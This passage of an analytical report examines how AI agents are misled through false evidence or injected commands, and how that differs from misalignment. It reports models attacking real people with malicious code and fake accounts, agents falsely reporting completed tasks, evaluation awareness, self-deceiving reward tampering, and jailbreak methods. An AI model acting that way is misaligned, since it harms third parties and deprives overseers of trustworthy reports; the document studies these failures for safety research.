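System A needs independent sensors or better cross-checks, while system B needs stricter limits on whose orders it accepts. Applying B's repair to A would leave A's score at 20 per cent.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of trials. With 800 trials of false evidence and 200 of injected commands, A would score 32 per cent and B 8 per cent, although neither system has changed.

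Measuring separate success rates for attacks on evidence and attacks on goals can still miss an attack that works only in combination. In the mixed case at the invented junction, the car drove on only because its belief and its penalty had both fallen. A laboratory that tested each attack alone would record a success rate of zero for both.

A full test therefore needs four conditions: no attack, each attack alone, and both together. The no-attack condition is easy to neglect, but it shows how often a model gives the attacker's answer anyway. In the planted-sign experiments, InternVL did so in a third of the driving scenes even when no sign was present.

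### When only the observations are false

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced a formal model of attacks on evidence, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary hides the true state s and shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error.

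For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of being in state s is

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the false states ŝ in B(s), the first sum over actions a, and the second over next states s′. The false state ŝ appears only in the policy. The probability p of each next state and the reward R both depend on the true state s, so the agent acts on what it sees but earns its score from what is there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The paper proves that applying this equation repeatedly converges on the policy's worst-case score, so in a small enough problem testers can calculate the score without trying attacks one by one.

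An ordinary partially observable process can't represent this adversary, because observation errors in such a process have fixed probabilities. A person who hides the one sign that matters is more dangerous than a detector that misses 2 signs in 100 at random.

The worst-case score isn't enough on its own either. Suppose the invented car has a perfect detector, but an adversary can make it report a sign or no sign at will. The table gives the loss for two policies.

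| Policy | Sign, no attack | No sign, no attack | Sign, worst case | No sign, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the detector | 5 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Always stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Always stopping gives the best worst-case result, but a car that did this would stop at every junction in the city. In a more extreme example from the paper, with three states, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward under attack, while a policy of random choices still gets some. The paper also proves that sometimes no policy is best in every state, so testers may have to decide which situations matter most before they can say which system is most robust.

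Another theorem limits how much an attack can cost. The loss is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in a false state that the adversary may show, where

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|.

With γ at 0.9, α is 182 times the largest reward. At that setting, total reward can vary by at most 20 times the largest reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the distance is below about 0.11. With γ at 0.99, the distance has to be below about 0.01. The bound is more useful as a training objective. Zhang's group trained agents to keep their actions steady when observations changed slightly, which made them considerably more robust to strong attacks across ten simulated environments.

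### When the objective is the target

In this model, the agent pursues R and the testers use R to score it, which works as long as nobody can change R. The redirected car at the junction chose well according to its own reduced penalties when it drove past the sign, but it lost 100 according to the penalties its designers set. Testers who took the reward from the car itself would give it a perfect score. Testers therefore need a separate copy of the intended reward, and they have to keep the car's evidence accurate so that a false belief can't explain a failure.

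Attacks on evidence and attacks on goals also have to be tested at different stages. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) contrasts attacks on a trained agent's observations with "policy teaching", in which someone alters the rewards during training to change what the agent learns. A laboratory can test for the first using an agent that is already trained, but to test for the second it has to repeat the training with altered rewards and compare the result with a copy trained on the original rewards.

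An objective can also go wrong without an attacker, as in goal misgeneralisation. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguished this from a capability failure, in which the system breaks in an unfamiliar situation. A single robustness score does not distinguish the two failures, so Mikulik proposed one axis for capability and another for alignment, which here means the match between the learned and intended objectives.

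When both a system's evidence and its goals can be attacked, more robustness is not always better. If the system has the wrong objective, people may be safer when it gets confused in new situations than when it stays competent.

The capability axis doesn't fully describe how a misled agent fails. The agent's objective is intact, so its failure belongs on that axis, but only its perception has failed. Its planning may work perfectly, and better planning would only make it better at carrying out the mistaken plan. For attacks on evidence, testers would do better to measure separately how accurate the agent's beliefs are and how well it acts on them.

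Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader suggested inferring a reward from how the system behaves in the new situation, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. Another pointed to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. A more practical approach is to choose situations in which two possible goals call for different behaviour, and to score the system on each goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun created such a situation. Whether the agent got past the obstacles showed its capability, and whether it reached the coin showed its goal.

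### Driving models that describe the scene

Vision-language driving models seem well suited to separate scoring because they can describe a scene as well as recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tested three open-source models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. One scenario had a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the other had a concrete barrier beside a highway lane. The researchers added an adversarial image to each scene and checked the models' output every half-second as the car approached.

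They counted an attack as successful when a model recommended the attacker's action, which was either accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning towards the barrier. Across both scenarios, the models gave unsafe advice in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames with the image and 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without it. The group also recorded how often the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian or the barrier.

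| Model | Crosswalk: unsafe advice | Pedestrian mentioned, before and during attack | Highway: unsafe advice | Barrier mentioned, before and during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 92.3%, 21.2% | 79.2% | 88.5%, 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 89.7%, 34.8% | 75.6% | 91.2%, 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 94.6%, 48.2% | 81.7% | 87.4%, 52.1% |

Dolphins and LeapVAD have almost equal combined rates, 76.0 and 75.0 per cent, but LeapVAD did best of the three at the crosswalk and worst on the highway.

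The study scores descriptions and decisions separately and doesn't report how often both were wrong in the same frame. The totals do show the minimum share of frames in which a model mentioned the hazard but still gave unsafe advice. On the highway, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 81.7 per cent of frames and mentioned the barrier in 52.1 per cent. These add up to 133.8 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 33.8 per cent of frames. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's minimum is 16.6 per cent. Dolphins' minimum there is zero, so all of its unsafe advice could have resulted from missing the pedestrian.

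The overlapping frames look like decision errors, in which a model detects the danger but still advises driving into it. But the researchers counted mentions by keyword search, which would presumably also count a sentence denying that there was a pedestrian, so the calculated minimum is less certain than it appears.

Fernandez and colleagues designed the highway attack to change the advice without affecting perception. Mentions of the barrier still fell by 33 to 41 percentage points, so we can't reliably infer what an attack changes from what the attacker intended.

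The errors also persisted, with the longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or roughly three to four seconds. A rule requiring several frames to agree would therefore not have caught them. The paper describes its experiments as closed-loop, which normally means that the model's output moves the car and so affects what it sees next. However, its scores count unsafe advice, not collisions.

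Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored three kinds of error separately in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. When another vehicle in the simulated scene carried an adversarial pattern, Dolphins made perception errors in 28 per cent of cases, prediction errors in 56 per cent and planning errors in 78 per cent. The higher planning figure doesn't establish that planning is the weakest part. If the perception and prediction errors mostly occurred in different cases, together they could cover up to 84 per cent, enough for false beliefs to explain every bad plan. Only a count of which errors occurred together could settle whether they do.

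The same experiment suggests that the amount a description changes is a poor measure of false beliefs. A random pattern on the vehicle lowered a standard measure of shared wording from 1 to 0.58 but caused none of the three kinds of error.

### From one model to another

An attacker may not know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made an image for each of the same three models and tested it on all three, with five trials per pairing in each scenario. At the crosswalk, the images succeeded 71.7 to 84.4 per cent of the time on the models they were made for and 58.3 to 72.1 per cent on the others.

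The paper summarises this with a transfer rate, which is success on the new model divided by success on the original. It reports averages of 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on the highway. The transfer rate does not measure how strong an attack is, since one that works 10 per cent of the time on every model has a rate of 1.

The published transfer rates are also calculated inconsistently. The image made for LeapVAD succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1 per cent on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate by the paper's formula is 1.01. The paper prints 0.85, which comes from dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own image on OmniDrive. The highway figures have the same problem. Using the paper's formula throughout raises OmniDrive's average exposure to the other models' images at the crosswalk from 0.81 to 0.89, which makes it the most exposed model instead of the least. This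 weakens the paper's suggestion that OmniDrive's different vision encoder partly protects it.

The transfer study scores only the advice. It attributes 77 to 82 per cent of the models' vulnerability to the vision encoder, which would suggest that most of the problem is in perception, but it does not also count false descriptions. Combining the models' answers lowered the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, to about 60 per cent. The study tested camera-only research models in a simulator, and high transfer rates between academic models did not carry over to the four commercial cars.

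### Scoring injected commands

A system that ignores an injected command may finish the user's task or get stuck. One that obeys the command may also finish the task, so that the user notices nothing. Testers therefore need separate scores for the user's task and the attacker's goal during an attack, plus a task score without an attack. Three invented agents show how these scores can differ.

| Agent | Finishes the task, no attack | Finishes the task, under attack | Carries out the injected command |
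|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores nearly all outside text | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Stops work when text looks suspicious | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Follows any instruction it finds | 90% | 85% | 60% |

The first two agents have perfect security scores, but the first is of little use and anybody can disable the second. A prankster with a poster could make a car like the second block a road. GPT-5 behaved rather like the first agent when it ignored nearly all instructions in images, whether helpful or harmful.

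The attacker's score also depends on whether partial control counts as success, as it did in the 86 per cent figure that *AI Agent Traps* cites. It depends on how persistent the attackers are, too. Even after its extra training, GPT-5-Mini did worse against people who could adapt their attacks than it did on fixed benchmarks.

### Tests that deceive the model on purpose

Many tests of a model's goals depend on false evidence. Testers who want to know whether a model would sabotage its developers can't wait for a real opportunity, so they invent a company, its staff and its files, and watch what the model does.

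A test result is hard to interpret if the model doubts that the scenario is real. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 5 to a model, and it counts the harm to real people as 100. If it is sure that the people are real, it follows the rule. If it thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that they are real, the expected harm is 2 and it breaks the rule. A misled car makes the same kind of calculation, but here the testers supplied the doubtful evidence, and they may wrongly conclude that the model's goals are bad. They may also miss an unwanted goal, because a model that has one may behave well when it suspects that somebody is watching.

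*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute handled this problem. The institute had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks included making future models less inclined to preserve themselves, and each gave the assistant chances to do the work badly on purpose. Another model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's commands.

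The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but the ones that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly. When they could reason first, Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases, and Opus did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team couldn't see its reasoning. Mentioning a test also doesn't necessarily mean that a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

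Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as implausible replies from a simulated user, from suspicion caused by the task. To measure the first kind, they took tasks from the institute's everyday use of a coding assistant and reran them in the simulation. The models could barely tell the simulated versions from the originals, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often because the stakes were so high.

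AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the first kind of suspicion as mostly solved and the second as unsolved. The second kind may undermine a test less than it seems to, because if a real high-stakes task would make the model equally suspicious, the simulation still predicts what the model would do in that task. This no longer holds if the model becomes able to confirm that a real task is real.

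The rate of suspicion depends on how testers count repeated attempts. The model that runs the simulation can rewind a conversation and try again when the assistant becomes suspicious. If the assistant voices suspicion in the first three attempts but not in the fourth, the rate is 0 per cent for the last attempt, 75 per cent averaged over all four, and 100 per cent if one suspicious attempt is enough. The team reports these measures separately.

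### Changing the scenario one piece at a time

Testers can learn more from how behaviour changes between scenarios than from a single rate. *Propensity Inference*, another study by the institute, varied 12 features of 11 invented settings and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Six of the features should matter to an agent that plans strategically, such as a conflict between its goal and its users' or a threat to replace it. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less or for other reasons.

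The study models the odds of an unsanctioned act as

odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)),

where b sets the base rate for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature F. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as one from 33 to 50 per cent, because both roughly double the odds.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. More capable models were not clearly more strategic, but they tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals. Some of this may be harmless. In one setting, recent Claude models held back an email they had been told to send, often to ask the user about the conflict first.

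Whether an act would achieve anything made little difference to the models' behaviour. This is some evidence that they were not consistently pursuing an outcome, since an agent that cares about results shouldn't bother with an act that can't produce them. But the researchers don't know whether the models believed what the scenario implied about the act's effects. A model that misread this detail would look indifferent to consequences even if it cared about them.

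The first versions of these settings typically produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. Such tuning can bias comparisons between scenarios. If testers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour, the drop may be regression to the mean, because they selected the first version for its extreme result. The researchers reduced this risk by tuning on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

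### When the model takes real people for simulated ones

In a July 2026 test, the UK AISI gave models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The overall rate was 8 per cent, but it was 21 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and about 1 per cent for the other models combined.

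In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently carried out attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people.

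The second finding makes it hard to attribute all of the behaviour to a false belief. A model may reach a conclusion because it suits its goals, and correcting that belief may then not change what the model does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful acts in simulations as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model describes the people as simulated in its reasoning.

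XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

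That effect matters more than the awareness itself. Suppose two models each suspect a test in half of their runs, and each breaks a rule in 5 per cent of runs overall. One breaks it equally often whether or not it suspects a test, so its test results should carry over to ordinary use. The other never breaks it when suspicious and breaks it 10 per cent of the time when not, so in ordinary use it could break the rule twice as often as it did in testing.

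## Is an agent that does harm because it was deceived misaligned?

Suppose somebody hides a stop sign from a car's detector, and the car drives through the junction and hits a cyclist. The car still has the objective its designers gave it. Researchers disagree about whether it is misaligned, because some define alignment by what a system is trying to do, others by what information it has, and others by what it does.

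### Alignment as a matter of motives

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property *intent alignment* and said a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or know too little about the world to see that an action will have a bad side effect. Teaching the assistant more would improve the help but not the alignment, because alignment refers to motives, not knowledge or ability. By this definition, the car that missed the hidden sign is aligned, and adding a lidar unit would make it safer but not more aligned.

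The phrase "trying to do what the operator wants" can be read *de re*, as trying to do the particular thing the operator wants, or *de dicto*, as aiming to do whatever the operator turns out to want. Christiano means it de dicto. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still trying to do what the operator wants, so it counts as aligned. The robotaxi that drives to the airport because of a forged message counts as aligned for the same reason.

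The car at the junction fits this reading less well. It has only a list of costs and doesn't represent its designers' wishes, so it cannot be trying to do whatever they want. Christiano concedes that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system has very low capabilities, and that "trying" and "what the operator wants" are imprecise. For a simple car, a reasonable substitute is to ask whether its objective matches the one its designers intended. The misled car still has the intended objective, but the car with the reduced penalty does not.

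*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) still uses the narrow definition as a first approximation, and contrasts two dangers from very capable AI. A misaligned system pursues goals its designers did not intend, while an aligned system may serve people with bad goals. A car deceived by a stranger fits neither description, because its goals are right and the stranger is not the person it serves.

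### What the narrow definition leaves out

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, welcomed Christiano's definition because it splits the problem into motivation and competence. He argued that an AI trying to do what people want will still make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction.

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, found the split useful but objected that it made "alignment" too narrow. It classed helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs, as matters of competence. Dai considered both problems urgent and feared that the new label would make them look less important. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help might give its user moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai preferred an older, broader usage, in which alignment covers the whole problem of building advanced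 AI that produces good outcomes.

Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to rank research, and withdrew his remark that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives, so that people could discuss it on its own and compare its importance with other problems. He also doubted that he had changed what the term covered, since none of the definitions he had discussed when he chose it included defence against manipulation.

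Shah thought a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people work out their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. Dai answered that an AI cannot tell which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, because defending against it takes great competence, which an AI can't take its time to acquire. He thought manipulation was a more distant problem and therefore less urgent.

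A deceived agent's main difficulty is lack of time. An AI that is unsure what its user wants can often wait and ask, but a car approaching a junction has only a second or two, and the attacker chooses the moment. A misled car can hit a cyclist even though it has exactly the goals its designers intended.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, argued that good motives may not limit the harm at all. In Kosoy's scenario, a hostile superintelligence convinces an aligned AI that it is in a simulation, and the AI therefore takes an irreversible, catastrophic action. Shah replied that this would be surprising, and that an AI that could predict its user's refusal and acted anyway would hardly count as aligned. Kosoy answered that the AI might not predict the refusal, because the user in the simulated world would have approved. The scenario is speculative, but the point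 also applies to ordinary deception. Someone who controls what an agent believes about its user's wishes, as well as about the road, can use its wish to obey to control it.

Dai also raised the case of a well-meaning but careless AI that asks a superintelligent question-answering machine a question that sets the machine working towards a harmful end. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the AI would ask such questions. A system can therefore be aligned in one situation and misaligned in another, even by the narrow definition. If a planted sign actually replaced a car's goal, the car would be aligned before it read the sign and misaligned afterwards.

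### Did the system know?

Seven years later, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that defines misalignment by what a system knows. The paper divides the risks from AI into four areas by the kinds of remedy that would help.

| Area | What happens | Main driver of the risk | Does the hidden stop sign fit? |
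|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | the user is an adversary | there is an adversary, but not the user |
| Misalignment | the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | the AI is an adversary | the car does not know that the sign is there |
| Mistakes | a short series of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow | the real world is complex | yes by the definition, but somebody caused the error on purpose |
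| Structural risks | harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | incentives and culture | no, because stopping one attacker would have prevented it |

Whether a deceived agent that does harm is misaligned depends on what "knowingly" means. The paper adopts "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something", which includes biases that work like instincts and systems trained to honestly believe that a harmful action is good.

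The fuller definition is based on reasons instead of knowledge. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the system's surroundings. If an AI tells a joke about death without knowing that its user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic, and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

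Some physical attacks are clearly extrinsic. When a mirror deflected a vehicle's laser pulses away from a traffic cone, the information about the cone never reached the vehicle. An altered stop sign is harder to classify, because the camera captures the sign but the network misreads it. Suppose a probe trained on the detector's early layers finds the sign in 95 per cent of the images in which the detector's final output misses it. The car would then have the information in the sense that the fuller definition requires, and lose it through a weakness that came from training. Read literally, the definition could count an ordinary perception error as misalignment. Shah and colleagues probably don't intend this, since one of their examples of a mistake is an AI that fails to recognise sarcasm and recommends glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

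The two definitions disagree more clearly when an attacker plants a false belief. In the BadDreamer experiment, poisoned training made a car's world model predict that a delivery rider would vanish, but nobody tampered with the planner. The system is aligned by Christiano's definition because it is trying to drive safely, but misaligned by the fuller Google DeepMind definition because the harm comes from its training data and no designer would endorse it.

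The paper also gives a more practical test for telling misalignment from a mistake. It traces misalignment either to a flawed specification, such as a reward for the wrong thing, or to goal misgeneralisation, and notes that both are properties of the system itself. Investigators can therefore assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, but to find a mistake they have to look at where and how people use the system. For example, someone had to see the mirror to discover that it was deflecting the laser pulses, because examining the car's software could not reveal this.

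### A mistake with an adversary behind it

If the hidden sign fits anywhere in this scheme, it belongs under mistakes. But Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as cases without an adversary, and leave them out of the rest of the paper because ordinary safety engineering works well there. They add that where adversaries are likely, the defences against them should also be enough to prevent mistakes.

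That argument doesn't apply well to deception. The paper's defences against misuse stop bad actors from using dangerous capabilities, for example by training models to refuse requests, monitoring users or restricting access. These defences don't address someone who hides a sign, because that person doesn't need to make a request or have access to the model.

Its remedies for mistakes are more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on actions, and careful deployment in stages, as with self-driving cars. Deployment in stages reveals rare failures while the stakes are low. A natural error that occurs at one junction in 10,000 will appear about 100 times in a trial of a million junctions. But the trial won't reveal an attack that nobody has tried yet, even if people use it often later.

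None of this contradicts the paper, which describes its four areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The paper is also about harm on the scale of humanity, which is far greater than the harm from a crash at a junction. But it names military use as one of two settings where mistakes could plausibly do such harm, because the stakes are extreme and competition may rush systems into use. An enemy in war also has a strong reason to supply false evidence, so a category for deceived systems would be most useful there.

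OpenAI, by contrast, treats being misled as a possible cause of misaligned goals. The October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists "misaligned goals" as a risk in which the assistant pursues the wrong objective because of misalignment, misunderstanding the task, or "being misled by a third party" (OpenAI, 2025). The February version had the same heading but gave only the last two causes (OpenAI, 2025), and the October version added misalignment as a separate one.

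OpenAI's example of a misled assistant is one that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website, which is instruction injection. A car that misses a hidden sign has the right objective but fails to carry it out, so it would fit better under the document's next heading, execution errors, which covers cases where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake. So even a scheme that calls some deceived agents "misaligned" need not call all of them that.

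### Judging the system by what it does

Other definitions ignore motives and knowledge. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three ideals behind the word "alignment" and ask what has to match what in each.

*Task Reliability* compares a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. An AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs are less competent than they could be. The paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, used "aligned" this way when it called models that give untruthful or unhelpful answers "not aligned with their users".

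The car that missed the sign is misaligned by this standard if a better car would have seen it. If somebody has stolen the sign and no car could know that one belongs there, the car still fails to do what we want, but its output is as competent as any could be. It is then misaligned by one half of the definition but not by the other.

*Social Judiciousness* concerns whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens harmful trends in society. One missed sign is not a trend, but a company that put thousands of easily deceived cars on the road might create one, and the fault would then lie partly in the decision to release them. Under *Takeover Avoidance*, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The misled car causes an undesirable effect without optimising for it, so it is not misaligned under this ideal, which matches Christiano's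 verdict.

A behavioural standard can also require a system to behave well under attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked whether language models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way when a user constructs the worst possible input. The text attacks available at the time mostly failed, but the group showed that this was little evidence that the models were robust, because brute force could find inputs that caused harmful output and that the attacks had missed. Models that also accepted images were much easier to break, since small changes to a picture could make them produce harmful text.

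Text inputs turned out to be no safer. By 2025, Shah and colleagues had listed many kinds of *jailbreak*, an input that gets round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some tell the model to play a role, and others hide the request in a maths problem. Another method fills the input with examples of the unwanted behaviour, and preliminary evidence suggested that larger models were more vulnerable to it. More recent training has helped, but some people could still jailbreak GPT-5-Mini by adapting their attacks.

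*Adversarial alignment* in this sense is hard to achieve, and a car that misses an altered sign lacks it. But a test for it doesn't measure motives. A jailbreak can lower a model's score by deceiving the model about its situation, for instance by presenting a real request as fiction, or by exploiting a weakness in training without deceiving it about anything.

The table applies three of the definitions to the same set of failures.

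| What happened | Trying to do what people want (Christiano) | Knowingly causing harm (Shah and colleagues) | Task Reliability (Jha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mirror hid an obstacle | aligned | a mistake | misaligned, if a better system would have found it |
| Poisoned training made a rider vanish from the car's predictions | aligned | misaligned | misaligned |
| The car obeyed a stranger's planted sign | depends on whether the sign changed a belief or the goal | depends on whether the reason lies in the model or in the street | misaligned |
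| Somebody cut the penalty for running a stop sign | misaligned | misaligned | misaligned |

### Agents that could have checked

The verdict on the hidden sign changes if the car could easily have learned the truth. Christiano's definition partly covers this case. He writes that an aligned AI should decide whether to ask its operator a question by weighing how much the answer matters, how sure the AI already is, and how annoying the question would be. Deciding whether to check a fact about the road is similar, so an agent that never checks may not be trying very hard.

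We can put numbers on this inference with the invented car. Its detector reports nothing, so it gives the sign a probability of 0.02, and driving on has an expected penalty of 2. Suppose it could slow down for a second look that would settle whether there is a sign. It would then stop, with a penalty of 5, in only 2 per cent of cases, which is an expected penalty of 0.1. The look is therefore worthwhile if its own penalty is below 1.9. If that penalty is only 0.5 and the car skips the look, it is acting as if the penalty for running a sign were below 30 instead of 100. The redirected car, whose penalty for running a sign is 4, would never accept a penalty for a look, because it would drive on even if it saw a sign.

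Skipping an easy check is therefore some evidence of a wrong objective, but it can have other causes. The engineers may not have given the car a way to take a second look, or the deception may have been too convincing. If the deception lowered the car's belief to 0.001, a second look would be worth less than 0.1, and even a car with the right penalty would skip it.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to treat such cases in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark for software agents. They gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and compared what each agent told its user with the record of what it had seen and done. Each of the 477 versions of the tasks put the agent under some pressure, 123 of them by corrupting a file or the output of a tool.

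By the benchmark's definition, an agent that passes on corrupted information has not deceived its user if it "had no reason to recognize" the corruption. The AI judge that scores the runs is given a more lenient standard, under which it excuses any agent that trusted the information without recognising the corruption. The two standards can therefore lead to different verdicts on a careless agent that had good reason to be suspicious but noticed nothing.

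Suppose the car's owner asks it after the drive whether it ran any stop signs, and it says no. If the sign was perfectly hidden, neither the published definition nor the judge's instructions count the answer as deception. If the car's map showed a stop sign at that junction, the car had reason to doubt its camera. If it ignored the conflict, the published definition allows us to blame it, but the judge's instructions do not.

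The benchmark also tracks when an agent learns something. A result that arrives in one turn counts as known only from the next, so an honest statement isn't judged a lie because of what the agent discovered later. The same rule would be sensible for cars, since investigators who have seen the photographs can easily forget what information the car had received by the time it reached the junction.

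The share of scored runs judged deceptive ranged from zero of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models tested, so small differences deserve some caution. The rates measure how often agents misled their users, not whether the agents were misaligned, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about the agents' intent.

Their cases also show a weakness in judging agents by results. When a return label was unreadable, one agent told the user so. Another wrote its own file under the original name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

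### Agents that prefer not to know

Carelessness differs from avoiding the truth on purpose. If an agent maximises its expected reward, and the reward depends on what actually happens, free information can't lower that expectation, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent that turns down free information must therefore gain something by not knowing.

A badly designed penalty can create that incentive. Suppose the designers give the car 100 penalty points for every stop sign that its own log shows it ran, and 5 for each stop. If there is a sign at half of all junctions, a car that keeps its camera on and stops at every sign averages 2.5 points per junction. A car that switches off its camera before each junction and drives through logs no signs and gets no points. When it runs a sign, it really hasn't detected the sign, but only because it switched off the camera to avoid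 doing so.

Shah and colleagues count a similar case as misalignment. In their example, training rewards a stock-trading AI for making money and punishes insider trading only when someone catches it. Training may then select for a system that sincerely believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets what it did. The system would hold this false belief because it led to more reward in training. Claude Mythos 5 may be a real example, since it reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it attacked were part of a test.

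An agent that tampers with the input to its own reward, like the one that taped pictures to its lens, usually knows the truth and so causes harm knowingly. If the pictures later fool the agent too, its belief is false when the harm occurs, but we should still judge it by what it knew when it chose to tape them there. Otherwise an agent could excuse any act by deceiving itself beforehand.

### When a false belief hardens into a goal

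False evidence can also permanently change an agent's goal by giving it a false belief. A taxi might learn what passengers want from forged messages and then stop revising its estimate. While it is learning, the taxi is misled but is still trying to serve its passengers. Once the estimate is fixed, it heads for the wrong place even when the passenger objects, so it is no longer trying to do what the passenger wants in Christiano's de dicto sense.

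Kosoy asked Shah how to distinguish being wrong about what a user wants from pursuing something unrelated to it. Kosoy's example was an AI that tries to infer its user's goals from the user's behaviour, makes bad assumptions about how people act, and arrives at an entirely wrong reward. Shah thought such a system was not aligned, though he conceded that the case was fuzzy. He found it clearer that the system was not *corrigible*, which roughly means open to correction by its user.

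Openness to correction is probably the best way to distinguish a misled agent from a misaligned one, because people can test for it. If a taxi turns round when its passenger protests, it was misled, but if it understands the protest and keeps going, it has acquired a goal of its own, regardless of how it got that goal.

### What the label decides

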